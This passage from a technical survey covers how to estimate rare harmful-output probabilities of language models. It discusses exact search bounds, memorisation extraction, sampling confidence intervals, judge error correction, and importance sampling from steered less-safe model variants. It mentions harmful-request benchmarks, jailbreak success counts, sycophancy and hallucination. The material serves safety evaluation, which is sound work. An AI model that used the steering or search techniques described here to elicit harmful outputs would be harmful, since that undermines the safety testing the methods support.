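|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.483 to 0.487 | 0.092 to 0.316 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.464 to 0.473 | 0.683 to 0.969 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.487 to 0.530 | 0.606 to 0.996 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.514 to 0.534 | 0.214 to 0.434 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.477 to 0.490 | 0.763 to 0.978 |

The email outputs had at most 16 tokens and few plausible continuations, so 15 to 26 forward passes per prompt were enough for tight bounds. The toxicity outputs had up to 32 tokens, and the bounds were still wide after about 450 to 600 passes. For Qwen3-4B on the toxicity task, increasing the passes per prompt from 82 to 4,068 narrowed the average gap only from 0.268 to 0.178. Showing that bad outputs are rarer than one in a million would require the unexplored probability to fall below one in a million.

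Harmless behaviour can be especially hard to confirm because a model can phrase it in many ways. The method was also applied to Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. In 301 cases, the reasoning ended in a decision to refuse a toxic request. The search could prove a bad-output probability of at most 10% in only one of these cases, because the refusals were spread over many wordings, each too improbable to explore.

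Sharper decoding settings make the search easier. With temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8 and top-k 20, the average gap for Qwen3-4B on toxicity fell to 0.036 with 304 passes.

*BEAVER* proved that the bad-output probability was above 10% for up to 7.6 times as many prompts as a sampling method did with the same budget of 2,500 forward passes. But the sampling method had to give absolute guarantees, so it could add up only the exact probabilities of the distinct outputs it had drawn. For failures this common, it would be better to count the fraction of sampled outputs that are bad. With 2,500 forward passes, a model can generate about 78 outputs of 32 tokens, enough to estimate a rate near 70% to within about ten percentage points at 95% confidence.

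Each of these guarantees also applies to only one prompt. To cover a distribution of prompts, the authors drew prompts at random and calculated a confidence interval. For Llama-3.3-70B, they concluded with 95% confidence that at least 89.5% of the prompts in their toxicity distribution had a bad-output probability above 10%.

In a related approach, *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) limits the tokens considered at each step and gives the resulting tree to Storm, an existing program for verifying systems that behave randomly. Storm can then calculate, for instance, the probability of reaching biased text within that tree.

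### Searching for the rare failures

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) instead direct the search towards bad outputs. They take 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt, average the model's internal activations over each group, and use the difference between the averages as a "harmful" direction. The search favours partial outputs that are probable and whose activations point in that direction. If the direction is misleading, the search finds fewer bad outputs, but the lower bound remains valid.

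In one test, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B Instruct for the ingredients of an explosive and counted an output as bad if it named any of three chemicals. At temperature 1 with top-k 10, a budget of 1,000 tokens was enough to prove that the bad-output probability was at least $4.25 \times 10^{-7}$. Direct sampling with the same budget found no bad outputs, which gave only an upper limit of 0.052. The two limits are about five orders of magnitude apart.

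For another model, Microsoft's Phi-4, and a differently worded request, the lower bound was about $2 \times 10^{-14}$. The model may be very safe on this prompt, or the search may have missed most of the bad outputs. The lower bound alone isn't enough to tell which.

*BEAVER* compares its search with its own version of Nazeri and colleagues' method, giving both the same budget on 50 toxicity prompts. For Gemma-3-12B, *BEAVER*'s search proved that 47 prompts had a bad-output probability above 10%, against 20 for the other method. The test favoured a search that starts with the most probable texts, because bad outputs were common. It doesn't show which method is better at finding failures that occur once in a million outputs.

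### The probability of one specified output

When the text is already known, as in the work of Jones and colleagues, calculating its exact probability takes only one forward pass, because the model can process the prompt and text together, computing the next-token probabilities at every position.

This method is most developed in research on memorisation, which asks whether a model will reproduce passages from its training data, such as private information or copyrighted books. The common test gives the model the start of a passage and checks whether greedy decoding produces the rest. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) instead calls a passage extractable if at least one of $n$ sampled outputs reproduces it with probability $p$ or more. If one sample reproduces it with probability $q$, the condition is

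$$1 - (1-q)^n \ge p$$

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 1 13B, sampled with top-k set to 40, reproduced a particular 50-token passage from *The Great Gatsby* with probability 0.143, even though greedy decoding gave a different output. The chance of reproducing the passage at least once is therefore more than 50% in five samples and more than 95% in twenty.

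An output that differs only in punctuation would not count, though it could matter just as much for copyright or privacy. Cooper and colleagues therefore also accept texts within five token insertions, deletions or substitutions of the original. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) notes that no single pass can compute the total probability of all these variants. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are more than a trillion ways to change just one or two tokens of a 50-token passage.

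Cooper and colleagues find a lower bound with beam search. At each step, their program keeps the 20 most probable partial texts and extends each with its 40 most probable next tokens. At the last step it has up to 800 complete texts with exact probabilities, and it adds up the probabilities of those close enough to the original. For the *Gatsby* passage the total was at least 0.716, five times the probability of the exact wording. The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 outputs. On a different passage, with Llama 2 7B, it found 89.4% of the probability they estimated from sets of 10,000 samples.

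They counted a passage as extractable if this probability was at least 0.001. For OLMo 2 32B, 1.42% of 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data were extractable when only exact matches counted, and 2.57% when near matches counted too. The rate stayed close to zero for Wikipedia text written after the model's training data ended, which suggests that the additional matches weren't simply predictable prose.

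No fixed correction can convert the probability of one wording into the total. In the median extractable passage, the exact wording accounted for about 28% of the total for Llama 2 7B on *Gatsby*, but less than 0.1% for OLMo 2 7B on Wikipedia. For Llama 2 70B, the exact wording of 1,289 *Gatsby* passages had zero probability because top-k excluded at least one token, but their near matches passed the threshold. In one of these passages, the main variant differed only by a space after a dash and had a probability of 0.777.

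Memorised text is unusually easy for such a search to find. For a 50-token text to have a probability of 0.001, the geometric mean of its token probabilities must be about 0.87, so it stays among the most probable continuations at almost every step. If the model could phrase a harmful answer in millions of ways, each extremely improbable, the search would probably drop them from the beam early.

### What the criteria leave out

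A search needs much less computation if it can stop as soon as a text becomes bad. This works for a word list, because later tokens can't remove a word. Many other criteria depend on the whole output. For example, an answer may begin with a dangerous claim and then explain why it is false, and a reward model normally scores only complete outputs. *BEAVER* can wait until an output is complete before checking it, but then it has to explore every branch to its end. For toxicity, *BEAVER* defines an output as bad if the classifier flags any beginning of it. This makes early stopping valid, but it also counts outputs that the classifier would have accepted as a whole.

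Word lists also have gaps, so a calculation that is exact for the list can still underestimate the probability of swearing. The list used by Zhao and colleagues contains "bastard" only in lower case with a space before it, so it misses the capitalised form and misspellings. It also misses the word when a model writes it as two tokens, such as "bast" and "ard", neither of which is on the list. Checking the decoded text instead of token numbers would catch the split word but not the misspelling.

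The length limit also excludes failures. A bound for the first 32 tokens doesn't cover anything harmful that comes later, and many real answers are hundreds of tokens long.

All these methods also need the model's next-token probabilities. Developers have them for their own models, and anyone can compute them for an open-weight model. A tester who receives only text from a provider has to estimate the bad-output probability by sampling outputs and counting the bad ones.

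## Counting bad outputs among samples

To estimate a bad-output probability by direct sampling, a tester draws $n$ outputs from the model, counts the $k$ bad ones and divides:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{k}{n}$$

Counting bad outputs works for outputs of any length and any criterion. The estimate is right on average if the outputs are independent and the judge makes no mistakes, but real tests often meet neither condition. The estimate is also very noisy when bad outputs are rare.

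### How many samples are enough

The standard error of the estimate, which is its typical distance from the true probability $p$, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When the bad-output rate $p$ is small, an estimate of it from $n$ samples has a relative standard error of about $1/\sqrt{np}$. The precision therefore depends on $np$, the expected number of bad outputs in the sample. About 4 expected bad outputs give a relative error of 50%, and about 100 give 10%.

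| True rate | Samples for 50% relative error | Samples for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 40,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | 4 million | 100 million |

An estimate with a relative error of 50% is still very rough. A tester who expects four bad outputs has about a 2% chance of finding none and a 2% chance of finding nine or more. Sampling from a less safe version of the model can greatly reduce these numbers, but requires access to the model's probabilities.

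### When the count is zero

The usual 95% interval is $\hat{p} \pm 1.96$ standard errors, where the standard error is calculated with $\hat{p}$ in place of the unknown $p$. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that this interval shrinks to a single point when the count is zero, as if the tester had proved that the model never fails.

A better approach is to find the highest rate at which a clean sample would still have a 5% chance of occurring. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives

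$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a tester finds no bad outputs in 10,000 samples, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. This follows from what statisticians call the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3 divided by the number of samples. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million outputs with no bad ones.

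Common safety tests are far smaller. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the chance that a model with a known failure rate would pass them without a failure. With one output per request, a model that fails once in 1,000 outputs has a 73.1% chance of no failures on the 313 requests of StrongREJECT, the set that Angell and colleagues used, and a 59.4% chance on the 520 requests of AdvBench, another set of harmful requests.

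A clean result can still be strong evidence against common failures. If the true rate were 1 in 100, a model would pass all 520 requests only 0.5% of the time. But a clean result barely distinguishes a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000, because it is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower.

### Exact intervals

When the count is above zero, the Clopper–Pearson interval gives exact limits from the binomial distribution. For 95% confidence, the lower limit is the rate at which $k$ or more bad outputs would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper limit is the rate at which $k$ or fewer would. With 10 bad outputs in 10,000, the estimate is 0.001 and the interval runs from about 0.00048 to 0.0018. (Angell and colleagues quote this interval in a footnote but misprint the upper end as 0.00018, which is below the estimate itself.)

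The usual interval would run from 0.00038 to 0.0016, which is too low at both ends. The Wilson interval, a common approximation that is more accurate at low counts, runs from 0.00054 to 0.0018. Because the Clopper–Pearson interval puts 2.5% in each tail, its upper limit for a zero count is about $3.7/n$ instead of $3/n$.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson or Bayesian intervals because exact ones are wider than necessary. In their simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. But they drew the true rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so the simulations provide little evidence about rates such as 1 in 10,000. For serious failures, an interval that is slightly too wide is at least cautious.

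All these intervals require the tester to choose the sample size in advance. Nazeri and colleagues plotted the exact limits for one prompt as samples accumulated, and the limits jumped whenever a harmful output appeared. A tester who samples until the first bad output and then reports $1/n$ overestimates the rate on average.

### Several outputs per prompt

Testers often draw several outputs for each prompt. If some prompts are riskier than others, outputs to the same prompt tend to be good or bad together, so each extra output adds less information about the average over prompts than an output to a new prompt would. For $N$ prompts with $m$ outputs each, the variance of the estimate is

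$$\text{Var}(\hat{p}) = \frac{p(1-p)}{Nm}\left[1 + (m-1)\rho\right], \qquad \rho = \frac{\text{Var}_x\left(P_{\text{bad}}(x)\right)}{p(1-p)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between two outputs to the same prompt. If a model has the same bad-output probability on every prompt, $\rho$ is 0 and every output counts in full. If it always fails on a few prompts and never on the others, $\rho$ is 1 and the repeats add nothing. The five outputs for each of 10,000 prompts in Zhao and colleagues' experiment are therefore worth somewhere between 10,000 and 50,000 independent outputs.

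The rule of three needs the same adjustment. Suppose a tester draws five outputs for each of 2,000 prompts and finds no failures. If the risk is equal on all prompts, the upper limit is 3 in 10,000. If the model always or never fails on a given prompt, the limit is five times as high, at 3 in 2,000.

In Kaur's example, taken from the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, the model gave a response more harmful than a reference refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The exact interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses. Anywhere from 4 to 20 of the 1,640 responses could have been harmful, so the rate per response is unknown.

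The cluster bootstrap accounts for this correlation without a formula. A program draws $N$ prompts at random from the test set, with replacement, and keeps all the outputs for each one. It calculates the bad-output rate in this sample and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of these rates form the interval. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) uses this procedure with 100 prompts, 100 outputs per prompt and 2,000 repetitions. Resampling individual outputs as if they were independent would make the interval too narrow, according to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations.

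A hierarchical bootstrap also resamples the outputs within each drawn prompt. It gives wider intervals, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026).

Neither version works well when bad outputs are very rare. If the data contain none, no resample will contain any, and the interval again shrinks to zero. If all the bad outputs come from three prompts, about 5% of resamples will miss all three, so the lower limit will be zero no matter how many bad outputs those prompts produced. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* tests a partial remedy, adding an invented case to the data before resampling.

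Small prompt sets can also make significance tests disagree. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used 20 prompts with 84 outputs each. For one effect on harmful answers, a standard test gave a p-value of 0.025, but the cluster bootstrap gave 0.18 because harmful answers hardly varied in a few of the resamples.

### Several training runs

Testing one trained model thoroughly isn't enough to compare training methods. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the data, and a number called the seed determines them. Running the same method with another seed produces a different model, possibly with a different bad-output probability. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the true probability between runs and $v$ is the average sampling variance within a run, the average over $R$ runs has variance

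$$\frac{\sigma^2 + v}{R}$$

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, derive this formula for a different performance measure. Drawing more test outputs reduces only $v$, while more training runs reduce the whole variance. (The formula assumes a fresh test set for each run. If all runs share one test set, a similar formula applies, but the result holds only for that test set.)

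Suppose a method produces models with an average bad-output rate of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.0003 between runs. With ten runs and 50,000 independent outputs from each, the standard error of the estimated average is about 0.000105. Unlimited outputs per run would reduce it only to 0.000095, but ten more runs of the same size would reduce it to 0.000074.

Published comparisons often use very few runs. In an experiment with image models, Knopov compared two training methods with two runs each and failed to show that they performed within 0.01 of each other. Knopov and Shvai later calculated that the experiment had about a 3% chance of showing this. An 80% chance would have required 12 runs per method, even if the methods were exactly equal.

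To include this uncertainty in the interval, a program can resample both the runs and the prompts. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) introduced one such procedure, the Multi-Bootstrap. If the two methods' runs come in pairs, for instance because both runs in a pair started from the same model, the program resamples the pairs. Otherwise it resamples each method's runs separately.

The choice of what to resample can change a conclusion. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), which is not about language models, reports an effect of 0.0037 from five seeds. Averaging over the seeds and resampling only the households in the data gave an interval of 0.0004 to 0.0075, which excludes zero. Resampling the seeds as well widened the interval to −0.0031 to 0.0128, which includes zero. With only two or three runs, even resampling the seeds tends to understate the variation between runs, and picking the best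 of several noisy runs adds bias.

### What 10,000 outputs per request reveal

Angell and colleagues tested five models on the 313 StrongREJECT requests. They compared each model's greedy answer to a request with 10,000 sampled outputs, for a total of 3.13 million samples per model. None of the requests contained a jailbreak, meaning wording designed to get around a model's safety training.

A Gemma 2B language model fine-tuned as a judge scored every output. One answer warned that fake passports are illegal but then offered general steps for making one. It scored 0.75, just enough to count as harmful.

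| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy output | Requests with at least one harmful output in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The models' ranking depended on the number of outputs sampled per request. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had the same result with greedy decoding. In a smaller test with 100 outputs for each of 100 requests, Qwen2.5-7B produced at least one harmful output on 17% of requests and Llama-3.1-8B on 11%. Beyond about 1,000 outputs per request, Llama-3.1-8B produced harmful outputs on a larger share of requests than Qwen2.5-7B.

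The share of requests with at least one bad output can rank models differently from the average bad-output rate. Suppose one model has a 0.03% probability of a bad output on every request, while another has a 50% probability on 2% of requests and zero on the rest. With 10,000 outputs sampled per request, the first model will produce at least one bad output on about 95% of requests, and the second on only 2%. But the second model's average rate is 1%, about 33 times that of the first.

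For Llama-3.1-8B, 74.0% of requests produced at least one harmful output in 10,000 samples. The average rate of harmful outputs could be anywhere from about 0.00007, if each of those requests produced only one, to 0.74, if every output to them was harmful. The table also doesn't prove that the remaining requests are safe, since a request with no harmful outputs in 10,000 samples could still have a rate of up to about 3 in 10,000.

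*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) drew 100 answers to each of 50 requests. It notes that a jailbreak's success on at least one of 100 attempts doesn't estimate the probability that a single response is bad.

In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) estimated the failure rate per output, using about 90 prompts from 18 risk categories. Models with similar scores from three outputs per prompt at temperature 0 could have substantially different failure rates when he sampled more outputs per prompt at temperatures up to 0.8. Broadwater counted gibberish as a failure too, so the failure rates are not rates of harmful output. He also warns that server conditions could make successive outputs correlated, which would make the intervals too narrow.

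### When most flags are wrong

So far the calculations have assumed a perfect judge. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000, and the judge flags 90% of bad outputs and 1 in 1,000 good ones. A million outputs contain 100 bad ones, of which the judge flags 90. It also flags about 1,000 good outputs. Only 8% of the flags are correct, and the measured rate of 0.00109 is about eleven times the true one. Drawing more samples would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

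Real judges can be much worse than this. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, compared its judge with human labels on 500 outputs. The judge flagged 43 of the 314 outputs that people considered safe, or 14%. In all 43, the model had refused and then discussed the topic harmlessly, for example by explaining the danger. The judge missed only 3 of the 186 unsafe outputs.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people checked 6,642 outputs that the StrongREJECT judge had scored above 0.5 and found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and not harmful.) The reviewers counted even partial compliance as harmful, so a strict definition of harm doesn't explain the low share.

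Angell and colleagues used the same judge, but the 22% can't be applied directly to their data. Most of the outputs in the audit came from attacks on the models, and some of those attacks search for outputs that the judge will flag. The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common bad outputs are. If 1 in 100 outputs were bad, 90% of the flags from the judge in the example above would be correct.

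Still, a measure based on "at least one" flag is unusually sensitive to judge error. With 10,000 outputs per request, a judge that wrongly flagged just 1 in 10,000 harmless outputs would give 63% of requests at least one false flag. Errors seem to be rarer than that for Olmo-3-7B, since the judge flagged none of its outputs on 82% of requests. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy varied with the model whose outputs they judged, so the judge could make more mistakes on the other models.

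### Correcting for the judge's errors

If $s$ is the share of bad outputs that the judge flags and $f$ is the share of good outputs that it flags, the expected rate of flags is $a = sp + f(1-p)$. Solving for $p$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical testing:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{a - f}{s - f}$$

In the example, $(0.00109 - 0.001)/(0.9 - 0.001) \approx 0.0001$, which is the true rate. But the tester has to estimate $f$ from human-labelled outputs. An estimate of 0.0009 would double the corrected rate to 0.0002, and an estimate of 0.0012 would make it negative.

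Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected estimate. If people label $m_0$ good and $m_1$ bad outputs, it is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{a(1-a)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + p^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}\right]$$

More samples from the model reduce only the first term. When $p$ is close to zero, the third term almost disappears, and the number of labelled good outputs limits the precision. In the example, a relative error of 50% would require about 500,000 labelled good outputs, even with unlimited samples from the model.

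Lee and colleagues also propose an interval that adds one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary error to each labelled group. This helps at ordinary rates, but with 1,000 labelled good outputs and no false flags, the adjustment would set $f$ to about 0.001, which is ten times the rate in the example.

Recent papers disagree about which correction to use. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares Rogan–Gladen with methods that use the labels more efficiently, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate. Lee and colleagues defend Rogan–Gladen because it remains valid even when the labelled outputs differ in kind from the tested ones, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

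That condition can fail when a tester compares models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used judges to grade two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, $s - f$ was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. In one comparison, applying the same correction to both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction.

Fiedler recommends checking that $s - f$ is large and similar across models. For rare failures this isn't enough, because small differences in $f$ can matter even when $s - f$ is close to 1. If two models both fail once in 10,000 outputs, but the judge's false-positive rate $f$ is 0.0010 for one and 0.0012 for the other, correcting both with the same $s$ and $f$ will give estimates that differ by about 0.0002, twice the true rate of either.

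Fiedler's simulations favour PPI++, which takes the bad-output rate in a labelled sample of the model's outputs and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts on the rest. But if the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 labelled outputs has a 90% chance of containing no bad ones.

A tester can combine the correction with the cluster bootstrap. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a judge that decides whether two comments on a scientific paper are similar. Each of its 10,000 repetitions resamples the papers, draws new values of the judge's two accuracy rates from binomial distributions based on 164 labelled pairs, and applies the correction. For bad-output rates, a tester would resample prompts instead of papers. However, if the labelled set contains no false positives, every new value of $f$ will be zero, and the interval will leave out the largest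 source of error.

For rare failures, it is often more practical for people to read every output the judge flags. In the example, they would read about 1,090 outputs and confirm that 90 are bad. Dividing 90 by a million gives 0.00009, slightly below the true rate because the judge missed ten bad outputs. This method removes false positives from the count, but it underestimates the rate whenever the judge misses bad outputs. Estimating the fraction it misses requires a separate set of known bad outputs.

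## Estimating from a less safe version of the model

Direct sampling is slow when failures are rare, but developers can often make a variant of the model that fails much more frequently. A tester who can calculate an output's probability under both models can use the variant's failures to estimate how often the original fails.

### Importance sampling

Let $p$ be the original model's distribution and $q$ the distribution that the tester samples from, called the proposal. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ turns the bad-output probability into an average over the proposal's outputs:

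$$P_{\text{bad}}(x) = \sum_y q(y \mid x)\,\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\,B(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[w(y)\,B(x,y)\right], \qquad w(y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}$$

The tester draws $n$ outputs from the proposal, counts each bad one as $w(y)$ instead of 1, and divides the total by $n$. Suppose only one output is bad, and it has probability 0.0001 under the original model and 0.5 under the proposal. Its weight is $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$. About half the samples are bad, so the average comes to about 0.0001, the true rate.

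This estimate is right on average if the proposal can produce every bad output that the original can. If the proposal gives some of them zero probability, it never samples them, and more samples won't correct the estimate. Angell and colleagues require the proposal to cover every output of the original, which is stricter than necessary because good outputs add nothing to the sum. Both conditions hold when both models are sampled without truncation, but applying top-k or top-p truncation to the proposal alone can violate both.

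The best possible proposal is the original model's own distribution restricted to bad outputs:

$$q^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,B(x,y)}{P_{\text{bad}}(x)}$$

Every weight then equals $P_{\text{bad}}(x)$, so the estimate has zero variance and a single sample gives the exact answer. Nobody can use this proposal directly, because calculating its weights requires already knowing $P_{\text{bad}}(x)$. But it shows that a variant should produce bad outputs often, and that its different bad outputs should occur in the same proportions as the original model's.

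### How many samples it saves

Let $r$ be the share of the proposal's outputs that are bad, and $v$ the variance of the weights among those bad outputs divided by the square of their mean. That mean is $P_{\text{bad}}/r$, which gives a relative standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1+v}{r} - 1\right]}$$

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) splits the same expression into two parts, one for how scarce bad outputs are under the proposal and one for how uneven their weights are.

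Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000, half the proposal's outputs are bad, and the logarithms of the weights on bad outputs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. Then $1 + v = e^{s^2}$. With $s = 2$ and 500 samples, the relative error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2e^4 - 1}{500}} \approx 0.47$$

Direct sampling with 500 outputs would have a relative error of about 4.5, and would need about 46,000 outputs to reduce it to 0.47. The reduction in the number of outputs needed depends heavily on how even the weights are.

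| Standard deviation of log-weights | Relative error with 500 samples | Samples for 50% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.094 | 18 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 430 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 65,000 |
| (direct sampling) | 4.5 | 40,000 |

At a standard deviation of 3, importance sampling is worse than direct sampling, even though half of its outputs are bad.

Uneven weights also make the error hard to notice. When the standard deviation is 2, half of the total comes, on average, from the 2.3% of bad outputs with the largest weights, or about six of the 250 in the sample. When it is 3, half comes from the roughly one in 740 with the largest weights, and a sample of 250 has a 71% chance of containing none of these. The estimate will then usually be too low, and the spread of the observed weights will look misleadingly small because the largest weights are missing.

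### Why long outputs are harder

The weight of an output is a product of one ratio per token:

$$w(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}$$

Its logarithm is therefore a sum of $T$ terms. If the terms vary independently with standard deviation 0.2, so the two models typically differ by about 20% on each token, the log-weight has a standard deviation of $0.2\sqrt{T}$. Then $1+v$ grows as $e^{0.04T}$. At 100 tokens the standard deviation is 2, as in the example. Reducing the relative error to 50% takes about 24,000 samples at 200 tokens and about 70 million at 400. Real token ratios aren't independent, but small differences between the models still accumulate over a long answer.

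### A steered variant

Angell and colleagues create their proposal distribution by steering the original model, which means altering its internal activations while it generates. Stronger steering produces more bad outputs but moves the distribution further from the original's, so the importance weights become less even.

They use two further adjustments to keep the proposal close to the original. The first is to mix the two models at every token, taking the next-token probabilities as

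$$(1-\alpha)\,q(y_t \mid \cdot) + \alpha\, p(y_t \mid \cdot)$$

This guarantees that the proposal can produce everything the original can. It also limits each token's ratio to at most $1/\alpha$, but the ratios multiply, so with $\alpha = 0.5$ the whole weight can still reach about a million after 20 tokens.

The second adjustment is to switch back to the original model after a set number of tokens. From then on every ratio is 1, so the weight stops changing. In the example with a standard deviation of 0.2 per token, switching after 20 tokens would keep the standard deviation of the log-weight at about 0.9, however long the answer is. This works well if the first tokens largely determine whether an answer is harmful.

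To choose the steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point, Angell and colleagues use the cross-entropy method. Ideally they would pick the settings $\phi$ whose distribution $q_\phi$ is closest to $q^*$ in KL divergence. They can't sample from $q^*$, so they generate $k$ outputs with randomly chosen settings, reweight them, and minimise

$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w(y_i)\,B(x,y_i)\,\log q_\phi(y_i \mid x)$$

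over a grid of settings. This favours settings that give high probability to the bad outputs that the original model would itself produce. Scoring a new combination takes one forward pass per stored output and no new sampling. In the harmful-request test they did this on 10% of the requests, then used one combination for all of them.

A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a small variance, because variance depends much more on the few largest weights than KL divergence does. Still, for every model, the chosen settings had the lowest mean squared error of those compared, measured against large direct samples.

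### How the estimates compared with direct sampling

The main test used the same five models and 313 harmful requests as the repeated-sampling experiment. For each request, the researchers drew 1,000 outputs from the steered proposal and compared the weighted estimate with the rate in 10,000 direct samples. Most estimates were close to the direct ones, and they converged faster than direct sampling with the same number of outputs. Angell and colleagues put the reduction in outputs at 10 to 20 times, or 1,000 to 500 outputs instead of 10,000. Computation falls by less, because calculating a weight requires the output's probability under both models, and choosing the settings takes extra samples.

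They also tested two failures that can follow harmless requests, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and hallucination (invented facts). For each, they used 20 leading questions, such as one about the mating habits of the "Pacific Tree Octopus", which does not exist. A larger language model scored each answer from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for coherence and for the trait being tested, and an answer counted as bad if it scored at least 50 out of 100 on both. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer failure.

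The reference in these tests is unreliable when bad outputs are rare, which is where importance sampling should help most. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, a direct sample of 10,000 outputs has a relative error of 100% and a 37% chance of containing no bad output. Angell and colleagues acknowledge this noise, but they also excluded requests for which direct sampling found no bad outputs, which distorts the reference further. A request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of staying in the comparison, and if it does, its reference rate will be at least ten times too high. Some of the estimated rates are also far too small for direct sampling to check, such as the rate of 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4.

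Errors by the judge can distort the estimate more here than in direct sampling. In the worked example, bad outputs have an average weight of 0.0002, but good outputs have an average weight of about 2, because the original produces good outputs about twice as often as the variant. If the judge wrongly flags one ordinary refusal among 500 outputs, it adds about 2/500, or 0.004, to the estimate, which is forty times the true rate. A tester should therefore have people read the flagged outputs with the largest weights first.

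Steering requires access to the model's parameters. Angell and colleagues chose small sets of prompts on which failures were common enough to check, so the results don't show how well the method works on everyday prompts. They tested only single answers from models that don't reason before answering. For a reasoning model, the weight would have to cover both the reasoning and the answer, even if the judge read only the answer. The reasoning can run to thousands of tokens. A conversation would also require a simulated user, and its weight would be the product of the weights for each of the model's turns.

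### Extrapolating along a path between two models

Logit Path Extrapolation, a method published in 2026, uses a less safe variant without calculating weights. It blends the logits of the two models at every token:

$$z(\alpha) = \alpha\, z_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\, z_{\text{variant}}$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the variant, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the original. The tester measures the bad-output rate by direct sampling at values of $\alpha$ where failures are common, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extends the line to $\alpha = 1$. If the rate is 10% at $\alpha = 0.6$ and 1% at $\alpha = 0.8$, the predicted rate for the original is 0.1%.

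Such a line is expected in a simple case. If an output were a single token, and all bad tokens had the same ratio of probabilities under the two models and all good tokens shared another, the log-odds of a bad output would be exactly linear in $\alpha$. At low rates, log-odds and log-rates are almost the same, so the log-rate would be nearly linear too. For longer outputs, with many kinds of failure, the line is only an empirical regularity and may not hold for other models or behaviours.

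The method's developers tested it on Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model, and a less safe version of that model. Starting at $\alpha = 0.95$, they moved towards the less safe version in steps of 0.05, sampling 10 outputs at each step, until the model complied with the harmful request at least half the time. They then moved back towards the original, sampling 13 to 100 outputs at each step, until they found no failures, and fitted the line to the measured rates.

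The prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The developers kept the prompts that the original model never complied with in 100 outputs, then split them into those it complied with at least once in 100,000 outputs and those it never did. They measured how well each method separated the two groups using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt from the first group gets a higher estimate than one from the second. Logit Path Extrapolation reached the same AUROC as direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer outputs, and did better than importance sampling.

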